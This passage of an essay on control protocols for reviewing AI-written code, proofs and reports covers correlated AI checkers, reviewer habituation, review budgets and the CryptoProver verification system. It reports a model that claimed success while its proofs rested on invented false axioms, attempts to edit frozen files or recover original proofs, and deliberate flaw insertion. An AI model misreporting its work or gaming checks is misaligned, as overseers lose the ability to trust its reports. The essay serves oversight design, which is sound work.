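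These games didn't require anyone to recognise or hide a flaw, so the results don't show that copies would collude in a review. But they make it unsafe to assume that copies can't coordinate without communicating. An organisation can still act on a copy's objections, but it shouldn't treat the copy's approval as evidence against deliberate flaws.

Changing the information a checker uses can help more than changing the model. Zheng and colleagues gave pairs of AI checkers unsafe proposals, such as changes to access rights, and counted how many both checkers approved. The first checker's data could be out of date.

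| Second checker | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same data source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same data source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent data source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent data source | 22.9% |

These were small models, and the benefit of an independent source didn't reappear in a separate test on financial questions. But the reason for the benefit applies more widely. Two reviewers who read the same outdated supplier list can both approve a payment to a supplier the company has dropped, so one of them should check the live list.

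Changing the language of a specification has a smaller effect. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of incorrect specifications written by models. On one set of tasks, 10.1% of pairs in a single formal language had the same wrong meaning, compared with 5.7% of pairs in two different languages. On another set, the figures were 25.2% and 21.9%.

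### What other authors cost

A less capable model may be easier to trust, but it may miss too many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%, but a lightweight reviewer was no better than the original model. The author couldn't verify some of the records, so this is weak evidence. In Sion and April's study, a verifier from another company caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. They tried only one such model, which may have been worse at the task.

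People don't have enough time to check all of a model's work themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in popular repositories. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Reviewers can also become less careful as they gain experience with a model. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure its quality.

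Review of agents' work may be getting slower. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Its data also show that a growing share of these pull requests is reviewed. The longer wait may not mean more careful reading, since the reviewers in Yu's study took longer to respond but commented less.

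Using separate authors takes much less work if people write only the short part of each check. A person can write "$1,000 needs approval" in a few seconds and let the model write the test's setup, or write a one-page specification and let the model write a thousand-page proof. If a specification is too long for a person to write, a model can draft it and a person can decide whether to accept each line.

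### A model that writes only the inside of a proof

CryptoProver relies heavily on this division of labour. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used it to verify Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied the executable code, contracts stating what its public functions must do, and a trusted library of definitions and mathematical facts. The model could not change any of these and wrote only the interior of the proof.

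That interior included intermediate specifications, such as a claim about what one step of a calculation returns. A bad intermediate claim can't weaken the final result, so the model can safely write these even though doing so seems to breach the draft-only rule. If the claim is too weak, the proof of the public contract fails. If it is false, a sound checker won't accept a proof of it. During the run, a machine-checked counterexample exposed one false claim, and the model corrected it. Nobody had to review these claims because the contracts at the top and the trusted facts at the bottom stayed fixed.

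The run took 11.4 hours and cost $467. The library's developers had reported that verifying it took three people five months. The two efforts aren't directly comparable because people had already prepared the contracts, the trusted library and the order of the proofs for CryptoProver.

An early version of the system relied mostly on rules in the model's prompt. It reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proof obligations, but a human audit found 11 proofs that depended on axioms the model had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. Another five proofs broke other parts of the library. The only rule that a program enforced, a ban on changing the specifications, held for all 451 rounds of work.

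CryptoProver now has eight automatic gates that reject, among other things, new axioms, edits to frozen files and attempts to recover the original proof from the project's history. Without these gates and CryptoProver's other tools, the same model stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117. It reported success, but at least seven errors remained.

The gates can catch only the kinds of cheating they were built to detect. An organisation would still need people to read the contracts and, as with Philipp's software, a separate test for timing leaks.

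### A week with 60 hours of review

Suppose the company has 60 reviewer-hours in a week and the model offers this much work. All the figures are invented.

| Artifact | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of frozen statements | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| New tests | 300 | 2 | 10 |
| Patches | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Configuration changes | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Reports | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 590 | | 80 |

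The company is short 20 hours of reviewer time. Refusing proofs wouldn't help, because they use none. The reports take as long to review in total as the patches, even though there are fewer reports.

| Option | Hours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require rerunnable reports, which take 20 minutes each | 60 | Less time to look for omissions |
| Refuse 27 of the 40 patches | 59.75 | The company loses the value of those patches |
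| Review 13 patches chosen at random and accept the other 27 | 59.75 | Nobody reads 27 patches |
| Review 10 reports chosen at random and accept the other 20 | 60 | A single misleading report has a two-in-three chance of escaping review |

The best first step is to require reports that reviewers can rerun. This shifts work from the reviewers to the model, which has to supply its data, a script and a list of every run. In 20 minutes, a reviewer can rerun the script and check the claims that matter most to the decision.

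Refusing 27 patches is safe but gives up about $13,400 of work, at the running example's $500 per good patch. Accepting them all without review has an expected loss of about $257,000 if 1% are bad, each bad patch does $1 million of harm, and the automatic checks catch none. If containment limits the harm to $10,000 per bad patch, accepting them has an expected gain of about $10,700. Sampling is therefore reasonable for patches whose harm the company can contain, but not for the rest.

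Checking only a sample of patches also lets mistakes spread into later work. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents failed about twice as often on a request when the code they were building on contained an unnoticed mistake. A company that can't review every patch should first review those that other work will build on.

Some reports need more than 20 minutes. If five of the 30 could change a major decision and still need an hour each, the total rises by 200 minutes. The company could recover that time by refusing 100 of the 300 tests, preferably those for cases the existing tests already cover.

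The plan also sets aside time for only one review of each patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. If 13 of the 40 patches each needed another 15 minutes of review, that would add more than three hours. When the company requests patches at the start of the week, it should ask for fewer, so that reviewers have time for repeat reviews and aren't tempted to hurry.

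### Revising the rules

A control protocol should relax a default only for a narrow class of work, and only when measurements support it. Suppose some patches change only the wording on invoices, containment limits the harm from each to $10,000, and an automatic check catches 66 out of 66 planted flaws. The check's miss rate is then probably below 4.4%. If the check costs almost nothing, accepting these patches without human review is worthwhile as long as fewer than about half of them are bad. For payment patches that could each do $1 million of harm, the same test result would justify automatic acceptance only if at most about 1% were bad. A model could easily exceed that rate on purpose, so humans should keep reviewing those patches.

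Tightening a rule should take much less evidence than relaxing one. If a check misses a planted flaw, the organisation can return that class of work to human review the same day and investigate afterwards. It should also return the work to human review whenever it adopts a new version of the model, because a more capable model may write flaws that the old tests of the check didn't include. The protocol can tighten rules automatically, but a person should approve any change that relaxes them.

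The organisation also has to keep changing the kinds of flaw it plants. Zheng and colleagues tuned a set of checks with a target of at most 5% unsafe actions per task. On new tasks with familiar kinds of flaw, the rate was 1.9%. When they tested on a kind of flaw they had left out of the tuning, the rate rose to between 16% and 26%. The organisation can run a similar test by hiding some kinds of planted flaw from whoever designs the checks.

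Human reviewers' miss rates need the same attention. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long runs of approvals. Planting flaws every month would show whether a rising approval rate reflects better patches or less careful reading.

Better models can also make proofs cheaper, so the company can require them for patches that people now read line by line. CryptoProver took 62.3 hours and $857 to verify Curve25519-dalek with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 11.4 hours and $467 with Claude Fable 5. With proofs, the company can accept those patches automatically without trusting the model any more than before. It can't do this for everything yet. In Vero, where people supplied the specifications, the best agent completed all the code and proofs for only 27 of 43 projects.
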